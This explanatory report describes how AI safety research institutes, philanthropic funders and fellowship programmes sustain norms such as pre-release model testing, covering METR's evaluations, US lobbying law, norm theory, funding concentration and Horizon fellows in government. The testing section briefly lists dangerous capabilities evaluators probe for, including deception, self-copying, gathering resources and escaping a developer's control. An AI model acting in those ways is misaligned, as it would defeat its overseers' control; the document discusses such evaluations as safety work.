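# How research institutes and funders sustain AI safety norms through policy

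## What are these groups, and what does it mean to sustain a norm?

An artificial intelligence (AI) safety norm is a shared expectation about how companies should build, test or release powerful AI. Most of these norms began outside government, among university researchers, think tanks, charities and AI company staff, often with funding from philanthropists. These groups have since tried to sustain the norms by training and placing specialists, advising officials, holding conferences and speaking to the press. Whether this works over time is uncertain, because funders change their minds, governments lose elections and public interest shifts.

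### One norm, from proposal to practice

One example of a norm is the expectation that a developer tests a new model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. Beth Barnes, who led a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), said in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, that before companies build dangerous systems, and certainly before they connect them to the internet, someone should check whether they are safe. Her team had already tried such a check on GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, ARC made a preliminary evaluation of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own.

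In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out a fuller proposal. It listed nine dangerous capabilities for developers to look for, including cyber-attack, deception, weapons acquisition and the ability to escape from a developer's control. It also recommended testing alignment, meaning whether a model tends to put its abilities to harmful use. As a rule of thumb, developers were to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued goals its makers did not intend. A worrying result could lead the developer to delay training, restrict the release or tighten security. The paper's 21 authors came from ARC, policy institutes and universities, and from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, companies that would have to follow the norm themselves.

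Donors paid for much of the testing work. ARC's team became a separate non-profit, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Its first large funding came through the Audacious Project, a collaborative funding initiative at the conference organisation TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) explains that METR studied whether models can act as autonomous agents while the think tank RAND ran parallel work on misuse. METR's later supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the British government's AI Security Institute. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, but the companies cover part of its costs by giving it large amounts of free access to their models.

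The companies were also the first adopters. METR prototyped a plan under which a developer strengthens its safeguards as measured capabilities rise, and many developers have since published similar policies, known as frontier safety frameworks. Governments followed, with the United States and Britain each setting up a public body (since renamed) to test advanced models. In August 2026 the White House finalised a framework for testing the hacking abilities of American models, which *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes as voluntary. A month later the administration still had not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

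It is less clear how much the adopters committed to. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR warned readers not to regard the 2023 tests of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as audits. The testers worked under a confidentiality agreement, could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further to bring out hidden abilities) and never saw the version that OpenAI released. No one had formally agreed that the findings would inform the decision to release. Developers' participation has also been uneven. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's early work on OpenAI and Anthropic models as partnerships, but METR tested two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in early 2025 without any company involvement.

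Evaluators have since gained deeper access. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators that cover unreleased models, source code and training data, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact between the administration and leading AI companies. The signatories have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

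Nearly everyone in this chain can still leave it. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) points out that the large developers can limit what outside evaluators see and can do without them. In September 2026 Anthropic declined for the second time in a month to submit a model to Britain's institute, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A government can also cause a withdrawal. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the dispute to a White House demand that American officials review American models first. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has concluded that testing should be compulsory. *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (InfoCom, 2026) reports that on 30 November he proposed tests by state agencies or licensed third parties, arguing that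 one company's retreat from its voluntary pledges is enough to endanger the public.

### The organisations and their legal limits

These groups do different jobs. University centres, such as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, produce research and train people. Think tanks such as RAND turn research into advice for officials. Evaluators such as METR test models. Advocacy groups press for a particular decision. For example, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was formed in 2013 to win an international ban on weapons that select and kill targets by themselves. Funders such as the Audacious Project pay for others' work.

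Lab-affiliated groups are bodies that an AI company founded, funds or gives privileged access to. Large technology firms founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, and *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) reports that it brought together more than 90 companies and non-profits to work on best practice. The kind of tie affects how a group depends on a company. METR, for example, gets access from several companies but no money, so it doesn't rely on them for funding but does need their permission for some of its most valuable work.

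An organisation's legal form, more than the work it does, determines what it may do in American politics. Most university centres, think tanks and non-profit evaluators are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code.

| Legal form | Lobbying on legislation | Elections | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity, 501(c)(3) | Permitted, but not as a substantial part of its work | May not support or oppose any candidate | Can deduct gifts from taxable income |
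| Private foundation, a 501(c)(3) that usually has one main donor | Penalty taxes make it impractical, and also fall on grants earmarked for lobbying | May not support or oppose any candidate | Can deduct gifts, within tighter limits |
| Social welfare organisation, 501(c)(4) | No ceiling, if it serves the organisation's purpose | Permitted, but not as its primary activity | Cannot deduct gifts |
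| Super PAC | Not its function | May spend without limit, but may not give to candidates or coordinate its advertising with them | Cannot deduct gifts; the committee must disclose their names |

A charity that finds "substantial" too vague can opt for a numerical ceiling on its lobbying spending instead. The ceiling is 20% of the first $500,000 of the charity's annual spending, plus a percentage of any further spending that falls in steps to 5%. The maximum is $1 million a year, which a charity reaches once it spends $17 million. A large institute can therefore devote only a small share of its budget to lobbying.

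Lobbying has a narrow meaning in this law, however. Advice to an agency about its own rules does not count, and neither does non-partisan research that sets out the facts fully, or testimony that a committee of Congress has requested in writing. A charity can spend most of its time in Washington without touching its ceiling. The limit bites when a norm needs a statute, because someone then has to ask legislators to vote for a bill. For that reason a number of groups run a charity and a 501(c)(4) side by side, and a reader who wants to know what an institute does in politics has to look at both. (In Britain a charity may campaign for a change in the law that serves its purposes, but it may not back a party.)

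### What makes an expectation a norm

The standard definition of a norm comes from international relations. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, a 1998 article by Finnemore and Sikkink, defines it as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". The word "appropriate" separates a norm from a mere regularity. When someone breaks a norm, others disapprove and the offender usually feels obliged to give reasons. In the September 2026 quarrel over Britain's institute, for example, the White House gave the reason that the developers are American companies. That reason concerned which government should look first. The White House did not claim that nobody should look.

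Finnemore and Sikkink divided the life of a norm into three stages. During emergence, people they call norm entrepreneurs try to persuade others out of conviction, usually through an existing organisation. If they win over enough important actors, the norm passes a tipping point and a cascade begins, in which governments adopt it because their peers have and because they care about their reputation, even without domestic demand. Many norms never reach the last stage, internalisation, in which professional training, bureaucratic routine and law sustain the norm and people stop arguing about it.

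A norm's stage affects what happens to it when attention falls or a government changes. An emerging norm may disappear if it loses a single sponsor. A cascading norm can last without its sponsors as long as peer pressure holds, but that pressure can push others to abandon the norm once a leading member leaves. An internalised norm should survive a change of government almost unnoticed, since officials follow it out of habit.

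Pre-release testing seems to be a norm partway through a cascade. Companies adopt it partly because rivals and politicians expect it, as OpenAI's reference to the accord suggests, but its terms are still in dispute. Finnemore and Sikkink's model is an imperfect fit because it describes states. They put the tipping point at roughly a third of all states, but said that critical states count for more because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and by Amodei's argument each is critical in this sense.

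Inferring a norm from behaviour can also be circular. The reader's notes in adambrown.info's *Finnemore and Sikkink* accuse Finnemore and Sikkink of tautology because they infer a belief from the behaviour that the belief is supposed to explain. The same complaint applies to AI testing. Companies have commercial reasons to test their products, and Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* found that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies. Testing alone is therefore weak evidence of a norm, and how companies act when a test would delay a launch is better evidence.

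### Expert networks and the dispute over "AI safety"

Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, pointed to uncertainty as a reason governments listen to norm entrepreneurs. Ministers who face a technical problem often cannot tell what is in their own interest, so they turn to specialists, who explain causes and effects, frame the issue and propose policies. Haas called a network of such specialists an epistemic community. Its members have recognised expertise and share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy aim. By this definition, economists as a whole are a profession, but the Keynesians among them could be an epistemic community.

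Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, objected that most research on the idea had looked narrowly at scientists and at single cases. Belfield took from Cross five conditions under which such a community tends to persuade:

- the issue is uncertain and prominent;
- the experts have access to decision-makers and understand them;
- respected data exist, and the experts' goals fit those of existing institutions;
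- policy is at an early or technocratic stage;
- the experts are credible, and more united than their rivals.

He judged in 2020 that AI researchers met all five, but he expected the novelty to wear off and the subject to become more political. He thought their opportunity for influence might shrink but not disappear.

On this view, experts lose little influence when public attention falls, because officials still need technical advice. They risk losing more when the government changes, since new ministers can choose other advisers. They then keep influence mainly through the institutions they helped to create, where their way of seeing the problem has become part of the work.

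Unity is the doubtful condition, first because people use the name "AI safety" differently. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, describe a broad usage that covers any work to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including bias, invasions of privacy and misinformation. In the narrower usage, which they find common among safety researchers and organisations, the term means mainly catastrophic risks from future systems. They favour the broad usage, partly for the political reason that the boundary of a field decides whom governments treat as experts in it. The testing norm developed within the narrower usage. Shevlane and colleagues set aside harms that depend on wider social and economic forces, and harms from models that do important tasks badly, because they argued that other methods suit those harms better. That is a fair reason, but the exclusion left many critics of AI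 with little stake in the norm.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, thought the division between near-term and long-term concerns was overstated, but worried that policymakers who saw experts quarrel might start to treat them as competing interest groups. Stix and Maas recommended that the two camps agree on particular policies without trying to agree on their deeper reasons. They also urged quick action, because a shift in political mood could make progress much harder.

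### Windows, fading attention and reforms that unravel

Three further accounts, all from the study of American politics, deal with timing. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described three largely independent streams: problems that need attention, proposals that specialists have worked out, and the political mood. Change becomes possible when the three meet, which he called a policy window. Windows close too quickly for anyone to invent a policy while one is open, so people who already have a proposal have the advantage. On Kingdon's account, a fall in attention closes the window for new measures but has no particular effect on existing ones. A change of government can open a window as easily as close one, but often for someone else's proposal.

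*Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), by the economist Anthony Downs, describes how public attention to a problem rises and falls. In his issue-attention cycle, a problem exists for some time before most people notice it. The public then becomes alarmed, and confident that someone can fix it. Interest fades as people learn what a solution would cost, and the issue then gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals. Downs considered this decline normal, even when the problem remains unsolved. He added that agencies and programmes governments create during the alarm often outlast it and continue to have some effect.

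*Reforms at Risk* (2008), by the political scientist Eric Patashnik, follows major American reforms after their enactment and finds that many did not last. Congress simplified the tax code in 1986 and then spent years putting special provisions back. Airline deregulation lasted. Congress had abolished the agency that set fares and routes, and airlines had reorganised their business around the new rules, so hardly anyone was in a position to restore the old ones. A reform endures when it changes who has power and when firms have made investments that depend on it.

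Patashnik's finding applies to Downs's agencies as well as to statutes. An institute may survive after public alarm fades because it troubles nobody. By Patashnik's reasoning, a testing requirement would be safest from repeal once companies had built teams, schedules and insurance contracts around it, and professional testers stood to lose if it ended. A new government that tried to repeal it would then meet resistance from the regulated companies themselves. Where companies can easily stop complying, low public attention is more dangerous, because a concentrated interest can undo the rule while few people are watching.

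### Six checks of durability

A norm is durable to the degree that it still governs decisions after its first sponsors have lost office, money or attention. Durability is hard to observe directly, and people who argue about it often point to different signs. Six of these signs are worth checking separately.

- Name: whether the body or programme still has its old title. This is the easiest thing to see and the weakest evidence.
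- Mandate: what its masters have told it to do, and whether that still includes the dangers it was set up to examine.
- Budget: how much money it has for the task. The American testing body has an allocation of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press.
- Staff: whether it still employs people able to do the work, and whether anyone leads them.
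- Actual practice: whether tests take place, how early and with what access, and whether a bad result changes a release.
- Legal duty: whether a statute obliges anyone to act, and to do what exactly. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. As Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* noted, it will not open unreleased models to the state's new testing centre at Binghamton University.

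The checks can give opposite results. Suppose two countries each open an Office for Model Safety, with forty testers who examine every major model a month before release. In the first country, a new government dislikes the word "safety" and renames the office the Centre for AI Competitiveness. The forty testers stay, companies still send their models a month ahead, and twice a year a poor result delays a launch. In the second, the office keeps its name and the minister still lists it as an achievement, but its budget falls by three-quarters, thirty testers leave for industry, and companies begin sending their models on the day of release. A newspaper would probably report that the first country had abandoned AI safety and the second had stood by it, though only the first still tests models before release. Neither country legally requires developers to hand over models, so even in the first,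 a company could prevent the office from testing its models by refusing to send them.

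## Who pays for the work, and what happens when funding changes?

Philanthropists pay for most AI safety work done outside companies and governments, and one funder, Coefficient Giving, is much larger than the rest. Its support has let some institutes hire dozens of people and plan years ahead. Because so much of the money comes from one funder, one donor's change of mind or a fall in one company's share price can affect many groups at once.

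### The main funders and how they decide

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, advises donors on which grants to make. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million that August.

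Fieldbuilding means recruiting and training people, partly through paid fellowships, and helping new organisations start. Coefficient counts biosecurity separately. It appears to do the same with AI governance and policy, since Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund* lists those on a separate line from technical safety and capacity building. The billion dollars is therefore a poor guide to how much Coefficient spends on influencing governments. It is also a total of commitments, some of which recipients will receive over several years.

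Coefficient Giving usually finds projects itself, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for a new institute where leading mathematicians will work on AI safety. Coefficient says it moves quickly partly because AI may transform society within a few years. It also expects new donors to arrive soon, and wants organisations to be large enough by then to use the donors' money well.

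The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), financed mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $35 million in 2025. Several advisers separately estimate how much good each additional dollar to an applicant would do, and software turns their estimates into proposed grants. The donor decides how much weight each adviser gets. An applicant with one enthusiastic supporter can therefore do well even if the other advisers are unconvinced.

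Tallinn also helped found the Future of Life Institute, which makes grants and runs its own campaigns. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the Ethereum network, gave it cryptocurrency then worth more than $600 million, so it depends less on yearly fundraising than most advocacy groups do. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds. Pooled funds combine gifts from many donors and tend to support individuals and new projects. One of them, the Long-Term Future Fund, made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026. They total just under $35 million, a tenth of what Coefficient committed in August 2026.

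Older foundations have begun to work together on AI. In October 2025 the MacArthur Foundation, the Omidyar Network and eight others announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme. It covers work, education and democracy as well as security, so it is closer to the broad sense of "AI safety" than the narrow one.

Companies pay too, in cash or in kind. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several philanthropists in 2023 to create the AI Safety Fund, which began with just over $10 million. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers outside researchers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has started to fund work on AI risks.

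### Why the terms of a grant matter

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington, began with unusually secure funding. Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch it in January 2019, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It recommended a further $8 million in January 2021 and another $38.9 million over three years that August, the latter recorded in Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. CSET said it had more than $100 million in funding for 2019 to 2025, and that it already had over 50 full-time staff and had produced more than 120 reports.

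Five years of funding let CSET recruit specialists before it had a record to show other donors. It found other donors, but they gave much less. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* lists a $2 million grant over two years for CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity.

Policy groups usually get shorter grants. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance typically offers between $200,000 and $2 million a year for one or two years. Two years is enough for a research project but often too short to see a bill through a legislature and then advise the agency that enforces it.

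Funders also differ in how much they let a recipient decide. A project grant pays for an agreed piece of work, whereas an organisation can spend general support as it sees fit. If an election closes one route to influence, a group with general support can move its staff to another without asking each funder first, as it would have to with project grants. General support also avoids the American penalty taxes on grants earmarked for lobbying, although a charity may still use some of it to lobby.

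Long grants and general support do not remove the risk of relying on one donor. Epoch AI, a non-profit that collects data on AI progress, has secured a $68 million renewal over three years from Coefficient Giving, more than double Coefficient's support over the previous four years. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million gift from Coefficient in October 2026, which equals one year of that sum. Coefficient's gifts on the list add up to $47.8 million since June 2022, and those of all other donors to about $2.2 million. Coefficient has thus provided roughly 96% of the donations for which Epoch AI gives an amount. (The calculation leaves out gifts under $70,000 and Epoch AI's contracts with companies and governments.)

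### An illustrative example: eight months to find a new donor

Suppose a policy institute raises and spends $10 million a year, with $7 million coming from one donor, and has $5 million in reserve. If the donor leaves and spending stays the same, the institute has to draw $7 million a year, or about $583,000 a month, from its reserve, which runs out after about 8.6 months. The table shows how long the reserve would last in other circumstances.

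| What happens | Monthly shortfall | Usable reserve | Months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The donor stops paying at once | $583,000 | $5 million | 8.6 |
| The donor pays for one final year | $583,000, from the second year | $5 million | 20.6 |
| Other donors replace half the lost income | $292,000 | $5 million | 17.1 |
| The institute immediately cuts its spending by 30% | $333,000 | $5 million | 15 |
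| $2 million of the reserve is tied to a future project | $583,000 | $3 million | 5.1 |
| The donor is bankrupt, and the institute must return its last six months of gifts | $583,000 | $1.5 million | 2.6 |

Advance notice of a funding cut helps the institute more than extra savings would. A final year of payments adds twelve months, while doubling the reserve to $10 million would add fewer than nine. In practice, the institute would have less time than the table suggests, because its best researchers would start looking for other jobs as soon as they heard the news. A group that advises officials may lose its government contacts when those researchers leave, and new money would not restore those contacts quickly.

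### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Many AI safety groups lost a funder in November 2022, when the FTX Future Fund collapsed. The fund gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. He was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. When the fund opened in February 2022, it planned to give at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million across AI, pandemic prevention and other causes.

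The fund's staff resigned together on 10 November and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Organisations still waiting for promised grants had no realistic prospect of receiving them. Those already paid could not be sure of keeping the money, because American bankruptcy law lets an estate try to recover gifts that an insolvent company made in the two years before it filed for bankruptcy.

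Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist organisations, agreed in 2023 to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and the FTX foundation in 2022. The estate also went to court to obtain records of the $6.5 million FTX had paid to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. ARC decided without a court order to return a $1.25 million grant. It could afford to do so and continue working, and OpenAI published the results of ARC's GPT-4 evaluation four months after FTX collapsed.

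Open Philanthropy invited applications from groups that had lost FTX money, and SFF offered fast emergency grants, but neither promised to replace all of it. Open Philanthropy had paused most new commitments in this field after the collapse, and it applied a stricter standard when it resumed. The imaginary institute was luckier in one respect, because its other donors kept giving as before and no one else was competing for their help, whereas in 2022 dozens of groups turned to the same few funders at once. The field then depended even more on Open Philanthropy, because its main rival had gone.

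### When a donor leaves by choice

Donors that still have plenty of money also leave fields, as MacArthur did when it stopped funding nuclear security. In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several "sub-causes", which together made up less than 5% of its annual grants. It said that it had expanded into more areas than its leaders had time to engage with, and that it had made the decision itself, rather than Open Philanthropy's staff.

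Moskovitz gave a fuller account in the discussion under *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures*. He considered "PR risk" too narrow a description and said that controversial grants used up energy, attention and political influence, which were scarcer than money. He also thought the public would hold him responsible for whatever his grantees did. For example, he said many people in San Francisco disliked him because they thought he had supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. His only connection, he said, was a 2019 grant for unrelated work to a group that backed Boudin in later years.

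The effect on AI policy was greatest on the political right. Later in 2024, Open Philanthropy's AI policy staff confirmed that Good Ventures did not see itself as the right funder for some right-of-centre advocacy. They said they recommended such projects to other donors, and that good proposals were harder to find than money. Even so, Good Ventures, the largest donor, was least willing to fund this work just before Republicans took control of the White House and Congress, when contacts among conservatives were especially valuable.

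Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, thinks the reputational limits went further. In *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, he claims that to get funding, a project had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The podcast's hosts warned that the episode was one-sided, and Habryka had lost access to the funding. But his claim would explain how a formal exit from less than 5% of grants could discourage many more applicants.

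Other donors filled only part of the gap. A member of the research institute Rethink Priorities described its losses in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*. Another foundation agreed to fund the institute's research on insect welfare through 2026. The institute also raised some replacement money for its research on whether AI systems could have feelings, but it received no long-term commitment.

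### Do a few donors narrow the range of ideas?

Critics argue that when a few people fund a field, everyone in it learns what those people want to hear. This pressure can exist without any threat. One commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* admitted that he was reluctant to insult Bankman-Fried even after FTX had failed, in case Bankman-Fried became influential again. Researchers who hope for a grant have a stronger reason to be careful about what they say.

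Concentrated funding also makes these groups easier for opponents to attack. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026) uses shared donors and former employers as evidence that supposedly separate groups jointly planned a campaign to slow AI development. Shared funding does not prove that the groups planned together, and the article is openly hostile. Still, a group that gets nearly all its money from one source will struggle to persuade a sceptical politician that it reached its conclusions independently.

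Defenders reply that the work would not exist without these donors. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient's staff say that important gaps, such as policy advice in neglected countries, remain mainly because they and other funders receive few promising applications. Coefficient also funds groups that disagree with one another and that criticise the leading AI companies.

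Past withdrawals support much of this reply, since neither FTX's collapse nor Good Ventures' exit brought in enough new donors to replace the lost funding. However, a shortage of applications is weak evidence that the donors' preferences do no harm, because people rarely spend months developing a proposal they expect the main funder to reject.

Moskovitz partly agrees with the critics. He wrote in 2024 that having Good Ventures as the sole funder was making it harder to attract others, and that he wanted more donors to share both the cost and the responsibility. He had once suggested giving a lump sum to an independent body that would decide how to spend it. His staff told him critics would blame him for those decisions anyway. Such an endowment would still have protected its recipients if he later changed his mind.

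### Money from AI company staff

More donors are arriving, but many of them made their money at the companies that the groups are trying to influence. Anthropic listed its shares in autumn 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. AP's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the listing price. One per cent of that would exceed the $1 billion that Coefficient expected to commit in 2026. Anthropic will also put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of equity.

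Little of this has reached AI safety groups so far. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and donors may prefer other causes, such as global health or animal welfare. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this figure is a projection that depends on OpenAI listing its shares too. A philanthropy adviser told Spear's, in *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy*, that he had seen no hard evidence yet of billions going to major problems.

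The new donors have a conflict of interest even if they are sincere. Suppose an Anthropic engineer promises shares to a group that wants licences for powerful models. If the group wins and investors decide that licensing will reduce profits, the promised gift loses value. The donor may still support the campaign, but the group would be asking for a policy that reduces its own income. Even if no one tells it to, the group might prefer technical research or voluntary standards, which are less likely to upset investors.

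Groups that refuse company money can also face this conflict. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and he and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports a claim by the writer Kevin Bass that this stake helps fund METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models. Protos did not verify the claim. Moskovitz answered that the shares bring him no personal benefit, and Berger said the shares had not gone to Coefficient. These replies address private profit, but a foundation that holds Anthropic shares still has more to give away when the price rises. METR's rule against donations from AI companies and their staff does not by itself cover a foundation whose wealth comes from such shares.

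Stan concludes more broadly that independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on the market value of AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely those companies are to lose, say, 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted cited an AI model's estimate of 10% and thought the true figure might be higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily invested in AI, so the older donors might have to cut back at the same time as the new ones.

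Some recipients have added to this exposure. Epoch AI holds part of its own funds in semiconductor and AI shares because it expects the gains to come when its work matters most. A fall in share prices might matter less if it came from slower AI progress, since safety groups might then have less to do. But if prices fell for another reason, such as high interest rates, the groups would lose money while the models they study kept improving.

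## How do the groups place staff and advisers in government?

The groups usually find people with technical knowledge, teach them how Washington works and pay their salaries for a year or two while they work as fellows in a government office or a think tank. If the fellowship goes well, the office can then offer a permanent job. Other specialists reach officials by testifying, drafting proposals or joining the government.

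### From career advice to a permanent post

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit in Washington, runs the best-known fellowship for AI policy. It began as a trial programme at Open Philanthropy, which set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows in 2022. Remco Zwetsloot, who ran the trial, had helped launch CSET. Hiring technical experts with no policy experience seemed risky there, and few programmes trained them. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he said the plan had always been to create an independent organisation with several donors.

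Horizon starts by offering career advice through campus talks, individual coaching and a website. In April 2025 it added a part-time remote course for people trying to enter AI policy. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Program Director (Career Accelerator)* describes mentoring, help with job applications and grants of up to $100,000 per person. The course's second cohort had 45 participants.

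The fellowship is more selective, and applicants complete interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. According to the call for the 2027 cohort, reproduced in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), fellows train part-time and online from January to March in subjects such as memo writing and how the federal government works. In April and May they approach offices that interest them. Horizon makes introductions and prepares them for interviews, but each office chooses whom to accept. Nearly all fellows find a place. There is plenty of demand for fellows. When Open Philanthropy announced the original programme, it noted that TechCongress, an older fellowship, had received seven offers for each of its fellows in 2020.

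Horizon pays the fellows, and their host offices direct their work. The 2027 salaries are $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows. Junior fellows can go only to think tanks. In 2023, when most fellows earned $105,000, Zwetsloot said Horizon did not want to pay so much that it attracted people who would later refuse a government salary.

Groups place staff in federal agencies under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets an employee of a university, a state government or a qualifying non-profit work in an agency for up to two years, with a possible extension, while the home organisation continues to pay them. Members of Congress generally take fellows paid by outside organisations under House and Senate ethics rules, although Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) describes the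 Act as covering Capitol Hill too.

The last step is a permanent government job. The Senate Commerce Committee hired its Horizon fellow full-time. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that two more fellows received offers to stay in government. One had worked for the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the other for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. Once the government pays a fellow's salary, the job no longer depends on donors. Elections are a greater risk to congressional aides, who usually lose their jobs when their member loses a seat, than to career civil servants.

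### How many fellows stay?

Horizon has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was training another 35 in 2026, its largest cohort. By its own count, over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time roles in policy and government. Earlier, when that figure was 100%, Founders Pledge interviewed several current and former fellows for its *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. All said Horizon had influenced their decision to enter public service, but Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the programme's effect on careers with confidence.

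"Policy and government" is also a broad category that could include a think tank that relies on Horizon's own donors, or an AI company's policy department. To check the claim, an outsider would need a list of everyone who started the fellowship, including dropouts, with each person's employer one year and three years after it ended. They would also need to count government jobs separately.

Even if the 90% figure were confirmed, it would not show how much difference Horizon made, because people who apply for a policy fellowship already want to work in policy. A fairer test would compare the fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place in the final round. If 70% of those applicants were working in policy three years later, Horizon could claim credit for the difference of about 20 percentage points.

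TechCongress' 2026 group, the programme's sixteenth, has 15 fellows, all in Congress. Its *Where They're Serving* lists each fellow's name, office and subjects. Eight work for Democrats, six for Republicans, and one for the House Appropriations Committee on modernising how it operates. Many of them deal with AI, while others cover data privacy, consumer protection or energy. Horizon covers a narrower range of subjects, AI and biotechnology, but also places people in agencies and think tanks. It can therefore keep placing fellows if one branch of government loses interest, whereas TechCongress depends on Congress.

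### The dispute over donor-paid fellows

In October 2023, when the Senate was deciding how to regulate AI, a Politico investigation found Horizon fellows working for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The three were leading on AI legislation with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer. Another fellow had moved straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing that companies should need a licence to develop advanced AI.

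Critics feared that these fellows would steer Congress towards distant dangers. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said speculation about catastrophe would draw attention away from bias, misinformation and lost privacy. She also thought licences would protect the leading companies, since few others could meet the conditions. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argued that lawmakers have a short attention span, so if Congress was going to consider AI only once, it mattered a great deal which problem it focused on.

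Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said congressional fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

Zwetsloot answered that Horizon pursues no policy goals, does not test applicants' beliefs about long-term risk and does not direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy spokesperson Mike Levine said many of its grantees did not share its concerns about catastrophe. He also argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies and so help smaller rivals. Venkatasubramanian disputed this argument.

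Heinrich's spokesperson said that senior aides supervised the fellow and that the senator made the decisions. Young's office said that his fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. The fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee had worked mainly on the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises semiconductor manufacturing and research.

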